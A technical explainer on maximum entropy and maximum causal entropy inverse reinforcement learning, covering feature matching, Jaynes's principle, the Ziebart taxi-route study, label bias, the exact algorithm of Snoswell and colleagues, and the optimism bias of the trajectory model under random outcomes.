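# Maximum entropy and maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning

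## Background: inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which is a numerical score for each step of a task, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing the task, and looks for a reward that would explain them. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a family of solutions to this problem. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed the first version in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the aim was to model how taxi drivers choose their routes. A 2010 revision, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, made the method sound when actions have random outcomes. Gleave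 and Toyer (2022) call this revision the most popular formulation of the problem in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Learning a reward from demonstrations is useful because people can do many tasks that they cannot specify. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses motorway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and the number of lane changes. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could confidently write down the right weights for these factors. In practice, engineers adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right. Copying the demonstrator's movements avoids the need for weights but fails on the road because the traffic is different on every trip, whereas a reward still applies in new traffic.

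### Markov decision processes

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′, a reward r(s, a), and usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, one whole sequence τ of states and actions, with probability

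P(τ) = P(s₀) ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The return of a trajectory is its discounted total reward, Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), and an optimal policy maximizes the expected return.

Most of the theory in this area begins with a reward that is linear in features, r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is a list of measurable properties of the step and θ is a list of weights. For example, a commuter might drive from home to work by one of four routes. The states are stretches of road, the actions are the choices at each junction, and the two features are minutes spent and turns made. Summing the features over a trajectory gives its feature counts. With γ = 1, the return of a route is the dot product of θ and its feature counts.

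| Route | Minutes | Turns | Return if θ = (−1, −½) | Return if θ = (−1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 20 | 2 | −21 | −24 |
| High street | 18 | 4 | −20 | −26 |
| Back streets | 16 | 6 | −19 | −28 |
| Riverside | 22 | 8 | −26 | −38 |

A driver who minds turns only a little should take the back streets, and one who hates them should take the ring road. The riverside route is worse than the back streets on both features. Ziebart and colleagues built the same kind of model for Pittsburgh. Its states were more than 300,000 road segments, its actions were about 900,000 transitions at intersections, and each path had 22 feature counts.

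When the reward is known, the Bellman equation gives the optimal policy. Write V⋆(s) for the best expected return obtainable from state s, and Q⋆(s, a) for the best obtainable after taking action a there. Then

Q⋆(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′), and V⋆(s) = maxₐ Q⋆(s, a).

For the commuter, an algorithm can compute V⋆ by starting at work, where the remaining return is zero, and moving back one junction at a time. Suppose the four routes split at the first junction. Under the first set of weights, the turn towards the back streets is worth −19 and the turn towards the ring road −21, so V⋆ at that junction is −19. An optimal policy chooses only actions with the highest value, so it gives every other action a probability of zero, however small the difference in value.

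### Many rewards, and many policies

In the inverse problem, we have a record of the driver's trips but don't know the weights. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out this problem for MDPs and characterised the set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. The set always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy then has a return of zero and is therefore optimal. Doubling all the weights also leaves the best route unchanged. These cases are harmless or easy to spot. Gleave and Toyer point to a more troublesome kind of ambiguity, in which two rewards agree on everything in the demonstrations but differ in states that the demonstrator never visited. For example, trips recorded in summer provide no evidence of how many minutes the driver would give up to avoid an icy road, which someone would need to know to plan winter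 routes with the learned reward.

Abbeel and Ng got round part of the difficulty by giving up on the true reward. Let μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)] be the feature expectation of a policy, meaning its average (discounted) feature counts, and let μᴱ be the demonstrator's. Then, for any weights θ,

expected return of π = E[Σₜ γᵗ θ·φ(sₜ, aₜ)] = θ·μ(π),

so if μ(π) = μᴱ, then θ·μ(π) = θ·μᴱ, whatever θ is.

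An imitator that matches the demonstrator's average minutes and turns earns the same expected return as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, even if that reward is unknown. Matching is also necessary for this to hold for every θ, because if two feature expectations differ, some choice of weights gives them different returns. When the match is only approximate, the gap in return is at most the length of θ times the distance between μ(π) and μᴱ. So if θ has length at most 1, an imitator within ε of the demonstrator's feature expectation loses at most ε.

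Their algorithm uses this fact and keeps a list of policies. In each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes an optimal policy for those weights and adds that policy to the list. It stops when the margin falls to ε. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features k. They also proved that about 2k log(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))² demonstrated trajectories are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. The algorithm returns a set of policies, but none of the weights it finds are guaranteed to be the demonstrator's.

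The guarantee assumes that the true reward is linear in the chosen features. If the driver also cares about something the features miss, such as potholes, the imitator can fall short by an amount proportional to the largest error in the reward. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only that the imitator will match the demonstrator's performance, including any loss caused by the demonstrator's mistakes.

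People normally make mistakes. Suppose that over ten mornings the commuter takes the ring road four times, the back streets four times and the riverside route twice, perhaps through inattention. The averages are 18.8 minutes and 4.8 turns. This behaviour is optimal only if all three routes tie for best. A tie between the ring road and the back streets requires equal weights on minutes and turns, and a tie of both with the riverside route then requires those weights to be zero. The only linear reward that makes this driver optimal is therefore useless, because it makes every route optimal. For the same reason, no policy that is optimal for nonzero weights, and no mixture of such policies, has these averages. An imitator has to take the riverside route sometimes to match the driver.

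An imitator can do that by mixing policies. In Abbeel and Ng's construction, it picks one policy at random at the start of the trip and follows it to the end, so the mixture's feature expectation is the weighted average of the policies' feature expectations. Many different mixtures match the same counts, however, and this second ambiguity is the starting point of Ziebart and colleagues' method. In the example, matching the averages requires a riverside share of 20%. The share c of the high street can then be anything from 0 to 80%, as long as the ring road and the back streets split the remainder equally, because one trip on each has the same total minutes and turns as two trips along the high street. Maximum margin planning, an earlier approach by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, instead looks for one reward that sets the demonstrations clearly apart from all alternatives. It has difficulty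 with drivers like this one, for whom no such reward exists.

### Entropy and the least committed distribution

To choose among distributions that fit the data equally well, it helps to have a measure of how much each one assumes. Shannon entropy is the usual candidate. For a distribution p over outcomes x it is

H(p) = −Σₓ p(x) log p(x),

the average of −log p(x), with natural logarithms throughout. A fair coin has entropy log 2 ≈ 0.693. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has entropy 0.325, since its tosses are easier to predict, and a coin with two heads has entropy zero. The quantity −log p(x) is also the log loss of a forecaster who gave probability p(x) to the outcome that occurred, so entropy is the average log loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

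The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. In the discrete form that Hazewinkel gives in *Kullback-Leibler information*, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) (log p(x) − log q(x)).

This is the average extra log loss of someone who forecasts with q when the outcomes follow p. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. A forecaster who believes that the 90% coin is fair has an average extra loss of 0.368 per toss. One who believes that a fair coin is the 90% coin has an average extra loss of 0.511, so the order of the arguments matters. If q is uniform over n outcomes, the divergence equals log n − H(p), so the distribution with the highest entropy is also the closest to uniform.

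The physicist Edwin Jaynes (1957) argued in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* that, given partial information about a distribution, one should choose the highest-entropy distribution consistent with that information. He called this choice "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Any other consistent distribution has lower entropy, and so favours some outcomes for reasons that are not in the data.

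Jaynes's standard exercise for illustrating the maximum entropy rule comes from his 1962 lectures at Brandeis. As Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* restates it, someone has rolled a die many times and reports only that the average was 4.5, where a fair die would give 3.5. The task is to assign a probability to each face on the next roll. Many distributions have an average of 4.5. One of them gives 3, 4, 5 and 6 a probability of 1/4 each, but this rules out 1 and 2, which nothing in the report justifies.

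To find the distribution with the highest entropy, attach a multiplier θ to the constraint on the average and another, ν, to the constraint that probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero:

The condition −log p(x) − 1 + θx − ν = 0 gives p(x) = exp(θx) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = exp(θ) + exp(2θ) + … + exp(6θ).

The probability of face x is exp(θx)/Z(θ), where the partition function Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θx) over the six faces. The average determines θ, because the derivative of log Z(θ) is the mean of the distribution, which equals 4.5 when θ ≈ 0.371. Each face is then about 1.45 times as likely as the one below it, and the probabilities from 1 to 6 are 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347. The entropy is 1.61, compared with 1.39 for the uniform distribution over 3 to 6 and 1.79 for a fair die. When the data fix several averages, the solution has the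 same form, with a weighted sum of the corresponding features, θ·φ(x), in the exponent.

*Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) uses a counting argument to explain why a rule about ignorance should predict how a real die behaves. It counts how many of the sequences of M rolls that average 4.5 produce each set of face frequencies. For large M, frequencies with entropy H arise in more ways than frequencies with a lower entropy H′, by a factor that grows like exp(M(H − H′)). For the two distributions just compared, the exponent is about 227 after a thousand rolls. When M is large, almost every sequence that averages 4.5 therefore has face frequencies close to the exponential distribution.

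Jaynes noted that this argument holds only if the constraints include everything that shapes the outcomes. If someone has shaved the die so that 2 never comes up, the prediction will be wrong however many times the die is rolled. Jaynes considered such failures useful, because a persistent mismatch is evidence that the analyst left out a constraint. Models of behaviour therefore depend heavily on the list of features. If a commuter avoids the high street because of its traffic lights, that choice will look odd under a model that counts only minutes and turns.

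As with the die, the known averages do not determine a single distribution. Given the commuter's average minutes and turns, c, the share of trips along the high street, can be anywhere from 0 to 80%. Every value in this range gives the same expected return as the driver's own behaviour under any reward linear in the two features, but the forecasts for tomorrow morning differ greatly. The driver never uses the high street if c is 0, and never uses the ring road or the back streets if c is 80%. A model of the driver therefore needs another criterion for choosing among these distributions.

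## The maximum entropy distribution over trajectories

Ziebart and colleagues made this choice with Jaynes's rule: they take the distribution with the highest entropy among all the distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's feature counts. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper on the same taxi drivers, gives an example of what this rules out. Suppose a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by predicting that the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and on that trip drives in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges. That distribution has very low entropy, while the maximum entropy distribution spreads the miles and the crossings over many trips.

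### Derivation

Take a deterministic MDP, in which every action has a single certain outcome, as on a road network. Let φ(τ) be the feature counts of trajectory τ, with γ = 1, and let p(τ) be the probability that the model gives it. The problem is to

maximise −Σ_τ p(τ) log p(τ), subject to Σ_τ p(τ) φ(τ) = μᴱ and Σ_τ p(τ) = 1.

The steps are the same as for the die, with whole trajectories in place of faces. Attach a list of multipliers θ, one for each feature, to the first constraint and a multiplier ν to the second. The Lagrangian is

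ℒ = −Σ_τ p(τ) log p(τ) + θ·(Σ_τ p(τ) φ(τ) − μᴱ) − ν(Σ_τ p(τ) − 1).

Setting its derivative with respect to each p(τ) to zero gives −log p(τ) − 1 + θ·φ(τ) − ν = 0, so

p(τ) = exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ_τ exp(θ·φ(τ)).

Entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so this is the only maximum. Finite multipliers exist if some distribution matches the counts and gives every trajectory a positive probability. If a commuter took the ring road every day, no such distribution would match the counts, and the multipliers would grow towards infinity during fitting.

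We can read the constraint multipliers θ as reward weights, because θ·φ(τ) is the return of τ under the linear reward r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a). Trajectories with equal returns have equal probabilities, and each extra unit of return multiplies a trajectory's probability by e.

For the commuter who averages 18.8 minutes and 4.8 turns, the trajectory model gives the ring road, the high street and the back streets a probability of 26.7% each, and the riverside route 20%. Minutes and turns each have a weight of −0.036, so an extra minute or turn lowers a route's probability by about 3.5%. No nonzero weights could make this driver optimal, but the model still infers a mild dislike of long and twisting routes from the trips. The high street is as probable as the ring road and the back streets, even though the driver never used it in ten mornings, because minutes and turns don't distinguish the three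 routes.

The entropy in this derivation measures uncertainty about which trajectory the demonstrator will take, not uncertainty about the reward. Fitting the model produces a single list of reward weights, whereas Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning puts a probability distribution over rewards. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021), for example, blurs this distinction by describing the method as a way to find "a most non-committal reward function", although its derivation, like the original, optimises over distributions on trajectories. The trajectory can remain uncertain even when the weights are known precisely. Ten thousand trips by the same commuter might determine the weights to three decimal places and still leave the forecast for tomorrow spread over four routes.

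### Three equal routes

An older method turns rewards into probabilities one action at a time, giving each action a probability proportional to exp(Q⋆(s, a)), where Q⋆ is the return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. Ramachandran and Amir used this rule in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007, and Neu and Szepesvári used it in a hybrid method the same year. Ziebart and colleagues use a small example to show how it differs from their model. Three routes lead from A to B, all with the same return. Routes 1 and 2 share a road from A until they split at junction C, while route 3 leaves A by a separate road.

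The trajectory model gives each of the three routes from A to B a probability of one third. Under the action-based rule, the two roads out of A have the same best future value, so each gets 50%. At C the two remaining roads also tie, so routes 1 and 2 get 25% each. The rule would also give the routes different probabilities on the return trip from B to A, although the roads are the same.

Researchers who work on conditional random fields, a family of models for labelling sequences such as the words of a sentence, call this problem label bias. The action-based rule makes the probabilities add up to one separately at each junction. Routes 1 and 2 must therefore share the probability assigned to their common road at the first junction, which depends on the best route beyond C and not on how many good routes there are. In general, a route that passes through many junctions loses probability at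 each of them. The trajectory model makes the probabilities add up to one only once, over complete routes, so each route's probability depends on how it compares with every other route.

Label bias can even make the worst route the most likely. Suppose routes 1 and 2 each have a return of −10 and route 3 has a return of −10.5. The action-based rule gives route 3 a probability of 37.8% and the others 31.1% each. The trajectory model gives route 3 a probability of 23.3% and the others 38.4% each.

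Predicting one third for each route is not always better, though. If routes 1 and 2 differed only in which side of a small square they passed, most drivers would probably see two options at A, and a sensible prediction would be 50% for route 3 and 25% each for routes 1 and 2. The trajectory model counts every distinct path as a separate option, however similar the paths are.

### Computing visit counts without listing trajectories

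To find θ, an algorithm starts with some weights, computes the model's feature expectation, and compares it with μᴱ. If the demonstrations contain more motorway miles than the model's expectation, the algorithm raises the weight on motorway miles. It repeats these steps until the model's feature expectation matches μᴱ. This procedure also maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. The expectation is hard to compute because the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. For example, if thirty junctions in a row each have two roads to the next, those 60 roads form more than a billion routes.

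Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every trajectory by computing the expected number of visits to each state under the model. This is enough because the feature expectation is the sum, over states, of each state's features times its expected visits. Their algorithm computes these visits in two passes over the network.

The backward pass starts at the destination and computes, for every state s, the total weight Z(s) of all routes from s to the destination, where a route's weight is the exponential of its return. The destination has Z = 1. If action a leads from s to s′, then

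Z(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′), and Z(s) = Σₐ Z(s, a).

The ratio π(a | s) = Z(s, a)/Z(s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The forward pass starts with one visit at the origin and, at each junction, divides the expected visits among the available actions according to these probabilities. Summing the expected visits to s over all time steps gives D(s), the expected total number of visits to s.

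In the three-route example, let the return be −4 on the shared road from A to C, −6 on each of the two roads from C to B, and −10 on the direct road. The backward pass gives Z(B) = 1, then Z(C) = 2 exp(−6), then Z(A) = exp(−4) × 2 exp(−6) + exp(−10) = 3 exp(−10). Two thirds of the weight at A is on the road to C, so the forward pass sends 2/3 of a visit there and 1/3 along the direct road. It then splits the visits at C in half. The two passes thus give each route a probability of one third without listing any complete route.

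Z(A) can be infinite when routes can contain loops. Suppose a driver can always continue in two directions after each stretch of road, and each stretch has a reward of −0.5. Each further step doubles the number of paths and multiplies the weight of each by 0.61. The total weight of paths of a given length therefore grows by a factor of 1.21 per step, so Z(A) diverges even though every reward is negative. Ziebart and colleagues note that Z(A) is finite at the fitted reward weights if the demonstrated trips all end in a finite number of steps, but an optimiser might still pass through reward weights where it is infinite.

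### The exact version

Snoswell and colleagues showed that the two published passes are approximate, and Ziebart confirmed this to them in correspondence. The passes fail most clearly when actions have random outcomes. In that case, the 2008 model multiplies each trajectory's weight by its transition probabilities, so the rewards that follow an outcome affect the probability the model gives that outcome. The published forward pass leaves out this effect because it uses the unmodified transition probabilities. Snoswell and colleagues prove the mismatch with an MDP in which the starting state is uniformly random and every action leads to a uniformly random state. The published passes give every state the same visit frequency whatever the reward is, whereas the model gives higher probability to trajectories through states with high rewards.

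On a deterministic network, the passes can also be inexact because they use the same action probabilities at every time step. This is correct when every route ends at the destination and the backward pass has run long enough for the sums to converge. If the model considers only trajectories up to some maximum length, the right probabilities depend on how many steps remain.

The exact algorithm of Snoswell and colleagues keeps track of trajectory lengths. Let F(t, s) be the total weight of all beginnings of t states that end at s, and B(k, s) the total weight of all continuations of k states that start at s. With γ = 1 and rewards on states and actions,

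F(1, s) = P(s₀ = s), and F(t + 1, s′) = Σₛ,ₐ F(t, s) exp(r(s, a)) P(s′ | s, a);

B(1, s) = 1, and B(k + 1, s) = Σₐ,ₛ′ exp(r(s, a)) P(s′ | s, a) B(k, s′).

The partition function Z is the sum of F(t, s) over all states and all lengths up to L, the length of the longest demonstration. The probability that the model's t-th step goes from s by action a to s′ is then

F(t, s) exp(r(s, a)) P(s′ | s, a) [B(1, s′) + … + B(L − t, s′)] / Z.

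This is the product of the weights of everything that can come before the step, the step itself, and everything that can follow, divided by the total weight. Ziebart and colleagues earlier used the same combination of forward and backward weights in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, for deterministic roads and a known destination. The 2021 algorithm extends it to random outcomes, discounting and demonstrations of different lengths.

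With a discount, the weight of a continuation also depends on when it begins, so the basic version needs a separate backward pass for each possible trajectory length, and its running time grows with L². Snoswell and colleagues avoid the separate passes by adding a dummy state with no reward, which a trajectory can enter at any time but never leave. They pad every demonstration with visits to this state until it is L states long, so one backward pass is enough and the running time grows in proportion to L. In their tests, padding made the algorithm about 10 times faster on a grid of 16 squares and about 100 times faster on a grid of 64.

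Snoswell and colleagues measured the effect on reward learning in FrozenLake, a simulated 16-square grid on which the agent slips at random. They generated 50 demonstrations from an optimal policy, learned a reward from them, and computed a policy optimal for that reward. The error is the value this policy loses under the true reward, compared with an optimal policy, summed over all starting states. Over 50 repeats, the exact algorithm had an average error of 55.2. The 2008 algorithm had an error of 634.0 in every repeat, and its creators' 2010 revision averaged 596.7. The exact algorithm also gave the demonstrations a much higher log probability, −133 compared with −336 and −365. The exact algorithm's remaining error came from demonstrations that missed the goal by chance, since even an optimal agent reaches it only about 82% of the time on this grid. When Snoswell and colleagues kept only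 the successful demonstrations, the error fell to zero. FrozenLake is a hard test for the 2008 and 2010 versions because its transitions are random.

### The Pittsburgh taxi study

People travelling between the same two places often disagree about the best route. Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students who drove regularly to choose among seven routes between two familiar points, under six conditions such as rush hour and fresh snow. No more than eight students chose the same route under any condition, and four commercial mapping services recommended three different routes. In an earlier study they cite, only 35% of 2,517 trips followed the fastest route according to a popular planner. A model that predicts one best route will therefore often be wrong, and it gives no probabilities for the other routes.

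For the main experiment, Ziebart and colleagues recorded the positions of 25 Yellow Cab drivers for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours. They matched the recordings to their model of the Pittsburgh road network and split them into about 13,000 trips wherever a cab had stopped for long enough. After discarding roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403. The 22 features were the miles driven by road type, by speed level and by number of lanes, plus the number of turns of each kind. All trips shared one set of weights, and each trip's destination was a state where the driver stops and incurs no further penalty. To save time and limit loops, they trained on a fixed class of "reasonably good paths" rather than all possible paths.

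"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compares the model with three other methods. The simplest predicts that drivers take the fastest route, based on road speeds, and learns nothing from their data. The paper uses another, the action-based rule, to predict either the most likely route under its action probabilities or the route with the highest total reward under its learned weights.

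The third rival was maximum margin planning. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, look for weights under which each demonstration has a higher return than every alternative, by a margin that is larger for worse alternatives. A loss function ℓ(τ) measures how bad an alternative is, for example by counting the places it visits that the demonstrator did not. Some demonstrations may violate their margins at a price, so in its simplest form the method minimises

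(λ/2)‖θ‖² + the average over demonstrations τᴱ of [max_τ (θ·φ(τ) + ℓ(τ)) − θ·φ(τᴱ)],

where λ controls how strongly the method favours small weights. At each step, a planner finds the best route on a map that awards a bonus for departing from the demonstration. The algorithm then shifts θ towards the demonstration's feature counts and away from that route's. The trajectory model's update has nearly the same form, with the average counts over all routes in place of the counts of one route. Maximum margin planning needs only a fast route planner, and Ratliff and colleagues showed that it can learn from very little. From one example route on a satellite image it learned to follow roads in a different area, and from another it learned to stay hidden among trees.

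The commuter's ten trips show why maximum margin planning has difficulty with inconsistent drivers. Suppose that every wrong route has a loss of 1. We can match each trip with one that took a different route, so that every trip serves as the alternative once. The returns then cancel in the sum of the ten margins, so the average violation is at least 1 whatever the weights are. Weights of zero achieve exactly 1 and also minimise the penalty on the size of θ, so they are the solution. Maximum margin planning therefore learns nothing from this driver, whereas the trajectory model learns the small negative weights given above.

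| Model | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Trajectory model | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Ziebart and colleagues report that the trajectory model's improvements are statistically significant at the 1% level on all three measures. The gains in route prediction are small. The model matched 1.05 percentage points more of the distance than its best rival, and it matched at least 90% of the true route on about 165 more of the 7,403 trips. Predicting the fastest route matched 72% of the distance. The action-based model matched 0.44 points more when it used only its weights and not its probabilities, which suggests that label bias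 had little effect on the choice of a single best route.

The gain in probability is larger. A difference of 1.06 in average log probability means that the trajectory model typically gave the driver's actual route about 2.9 times the probability that the action-based model did. But this comparison is harder to interpret, because Ziebart and colleagues do not say whether they computed the model's probabilities over all paths or only over the reasonably good ones, and leaving out the bad paths would raise the probability of every remaining path. They also describe the measure as an average over training trips in the text, but over withheld trips in the caption of their results table.

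Having probabilities for whole routes makes other predictions possible. If a driver has gone from A to B and the destination is unknown, Bayes' rule gives

P(g | route so far) ∝ P(g) × Z(B→g) / Z(A→g),

where g is a possible destination and Z(x→y) is the total weight of all routes from x to y. The return on the stretch already driven is the same for every destination, so it drops out. In one example with five possible destinations, a westward start made the three eastern ones very unlikely, and the prior probabilities mainly decided between the other two. The fastest-route baseline and maximum margin planning have no such probabilities to work with.

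Snoswell and colleagues ran a similar test on taxi trips in Porto, with 292,604 road segments, 14 features, 13,551 training trips and 5,808 test trips. In the 2020 version of *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the exact algorithm matched a median of 64.3% of the route distance. Always taking the shortest path matched 50.5%, the 2008 algorithm 31.4%, and random weights 27.1%. Surprisingly, the 2008 algorithm did worse than the shortest path, though it had beaten every baseline in Pittsburgh. The problem with random outcomes cannot explain this, because the Porto roads were deterministic. The feature counts of the algorithm's predicted routes were typically 178 km away from the true ones, in a city where no recorded trip was longer than 29 km. The predicted routes must have been far longer than the real ones, probably because they went round in loops. In Pittsburgh,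 training only on reasonably good paths had limited such loops, and Snoswell and colleagues mention no similar restriction. The Porto result is good evidence that the published passes can fail badly on a real road network, but it does not show how much exact computation would have improved the Pittsburgh figures.

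## Why the trajectory model is too optimistic when outcomes are random

When outcomes are random, a demonstrator controls only their actions. The trajectory model gives one probability to the whole sequence of actions and outcomes, so it has to combine the demonstrator's choices with chance. It does this in a way that overstates how often risky actions turn out well.

### The 2008 approximation

Ziebart and colleagues started by imagining that chance has settled every outcome in advance. Let o be a complete list of outcomes, which gives the next state for every action the agent might take. Once o is fixed, the MDP is deterministic, and the formula for deterministic MDPs applies to the trajectories that o allows. Averaging over all possible lists gives

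p(τ) = Σₒ P(o) 1[o allows τ] exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ, o),

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. There are far too many lists to compute this sum in most problems. Ziebart and colleagues therefore made two assumptions: that the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour, and that Z(θ, o) is the same for every o. Z then comes out of the sum, and the probabilities of the lists that allow τ add up to the product of τ's transition probabilities:

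p(τ) ≈ exp(θ·φ(τ)) ∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) / Z(θ).

To see what this implies about behaviour, take logarithms of the weights in the backward pass. Write V(s) = log Z(s) and Q(s, a) = log Z(s, a). Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)).

An agent that cannot influence the outcome should use the average value, r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′). The two expressions are equal if all possible outcomes have the same value. Otherwise the trajectory model's Q is higher, because the exponential gives extra weight to good outcomes. If an outcome has probability p and value v, the log term is at least v + log p, however bad the other outcomes are. For example, a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of a reward of 100, and nothing otherwise, has an average value of 0.0001, but its value under the trajectory model is 86.2.

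Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) described this fault in their own earlier model in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. The model treats the agent as if it could choose the next state by accepting a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that state's probability. The penalty is 0.69 for winning a coin toss and 13.8 for winning a one-in-a-million lottery, so a large enough prize outweighs it even when winning is very unlikely. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derived the same formula another way and called the resulting values optimistic and the resulting behaviour risk-seeking.

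### The risky path

Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with an example simplified from Ziebart's doctoral thesis. An agent can take a safe route, which reaches a goal worth 1 in two steps, or a shortcut, which has an even chance of reaching the goal in one step or ending in a pit worth −100. The table below shows the probabilities without discounting. The causal model in the last column is the 2010 revision, which uses the average value of the outcomes.

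| Trajectory | Return | Chance of the outcome | Weight in the trajectory model | Trajectory model | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 66.7% | almost 100% |
| Shortcut to the goal | 1 | ½ | 1.36 | 33.3% | 6 × 10⁻²³ |
| Shortcut to the pit | −100 | ½ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 6 × 10⁻²³ |

The trajectory model takes the shortcut with probability (e/2) / (e/2 + e) = 1/3. Under the causal model, the shortcut has an expected return of ½(1) + ½(−100) = −49.5, which is 50.5 less than the safe route, so the probability of taking it is about exp(−50.5), or 1.2 × 10⁻²². The trajectory model also predicts that practically every attempt at the shortcut succeeds, although the odds are even and no policy can change them. The expected return under the trajectory model is therefore 1, but an agent that took the shortcut a third of the time would fall into the pit on one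 trip in six and have an expected return of −15.8.

The approximation causes only part of the optimism. In half of the lists o, the shortcut leads to the goal, so the two routes tie and the agent takes each half the time. In the other half, the shortcut leads to the pit, so the agent avoids it. The exact average over lists therefore gives the shortcut a probability of 1/4 and again almost never predicts a fall, because the agent acts as if it knew the outcomes in advance. Z is twice as large when the shortcut is safe, so assuming that it is constant raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/3.

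Discounting can make the shortcut more likely than the safe route under the trajectory model. If the agent receives each reward on arrival and the first step is undiscounted, the safe route has return γ and weight exp(γ). The shortcut's weight is still e/2, so the shortcut is more likely when γ < 1 − log 2 ≈ 0.307. Few applications discount so heavily, but the threshold rises with the reward. For a goal worth R, it is 1 − (log 2)/R, which is 0.93 when R is 10 and 0.993 when R is 100. In all these cases, the shortcut's true expected return is at most zero.

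### Learning from a cautious demonstrator

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) turned the risky path into a diagnostic test for reward-learning algorithms. They were concerned that an algorithm that mishandles randomness might infer from safe behaviour that the reward favours the risky route.

A small calculation shows how the inference goes wrong. Suppose that over 1,000 trips a demonstrator takes the shortcut 10 times and falls into the pit on 5 of them. Let the only feature be falling into the pit, so that its weight θ is the reward of the pit relative to the goal. The trajectory model matches the observed falls when

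½ exp(θ) / (3/2 + ½ exp(θ)) = 0.005, which gives θ ≈ −4.2.

The causal model matches the demonstrations when it gives the shortcut a probability of 1%, so ½θ = log(0.01/0.99) and θ ≈ −9.2. The trajectory model needs a smaller penalty because it attributes the low number of falls mostly to good luck. It predicts that the demonstrator takes the shortcut on 34% of trips and almost never falls. An agent that followed the causal model with this smaller penalty would take the shortcut on 11% of trips, eleven times as often as the demonstrator.

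These figures assume exact computation. With the two published passes, the shortcut's probability is at least one third, whatever the penalty, and half of the predicted shortcuts end in a fall. The predicted rate of falls therefore cannot drop below one in six, and fitting pushes θ towards minus infinity.

Adding a feature for taking the shortcut makes the exact fit worse. The model must now match the number of shortcuts as well as the number of falls, so half of its shortcuts must succeed. Because it overestimates the probability of better outcomes, it can reproduce even odds only if both outcomes have the same reward. The fitted weight on falling is therefore zero, and the demonstrator's caution appears as a penalty of 4.6 for using the shortcut. On a new map where a different road leads to the pit, this reward gives an agent no reason to avoid the pit.

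The bias harms prediction too. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey simulated a chase in which three agents moved around a four-by-four grid. Each agent had its own probability, between 0.2 and 1, of succeeding when it tried to move, and agents gained or lost by sharing a square. In each of six settings, the researchers trained the causal model and a version of the trajectory model on five trajectories of 40 steps and tested them on another. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better. The simulated agents planned optimally over a randomly chosen number of steps, so neither model had the advantage of describing them exactly, but the test was small and artificial.

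### Entropy from the environment

One might hope to avoid the approximation by applying Jaynes's rule directly, choosing the distribution over states and actions with the highest entropy. This introduces a different bias. By the chain rule for entropy, as Gleave and Toyer show, the total for a trajectory splits into two sums (with a fixed starting state and no discounting):

H(states and actions) = Σₜ H(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + Σₜ H(aₜ | sₜ).

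The sum on the right is the causal entropy, which measures how unpredictable the agent's choices are given what it has seen. The sum before it measures how unpredictable the environment is. An agent can raise this sum by choosing actions with uncertain outcomes, even if it has no other reason to choose them.

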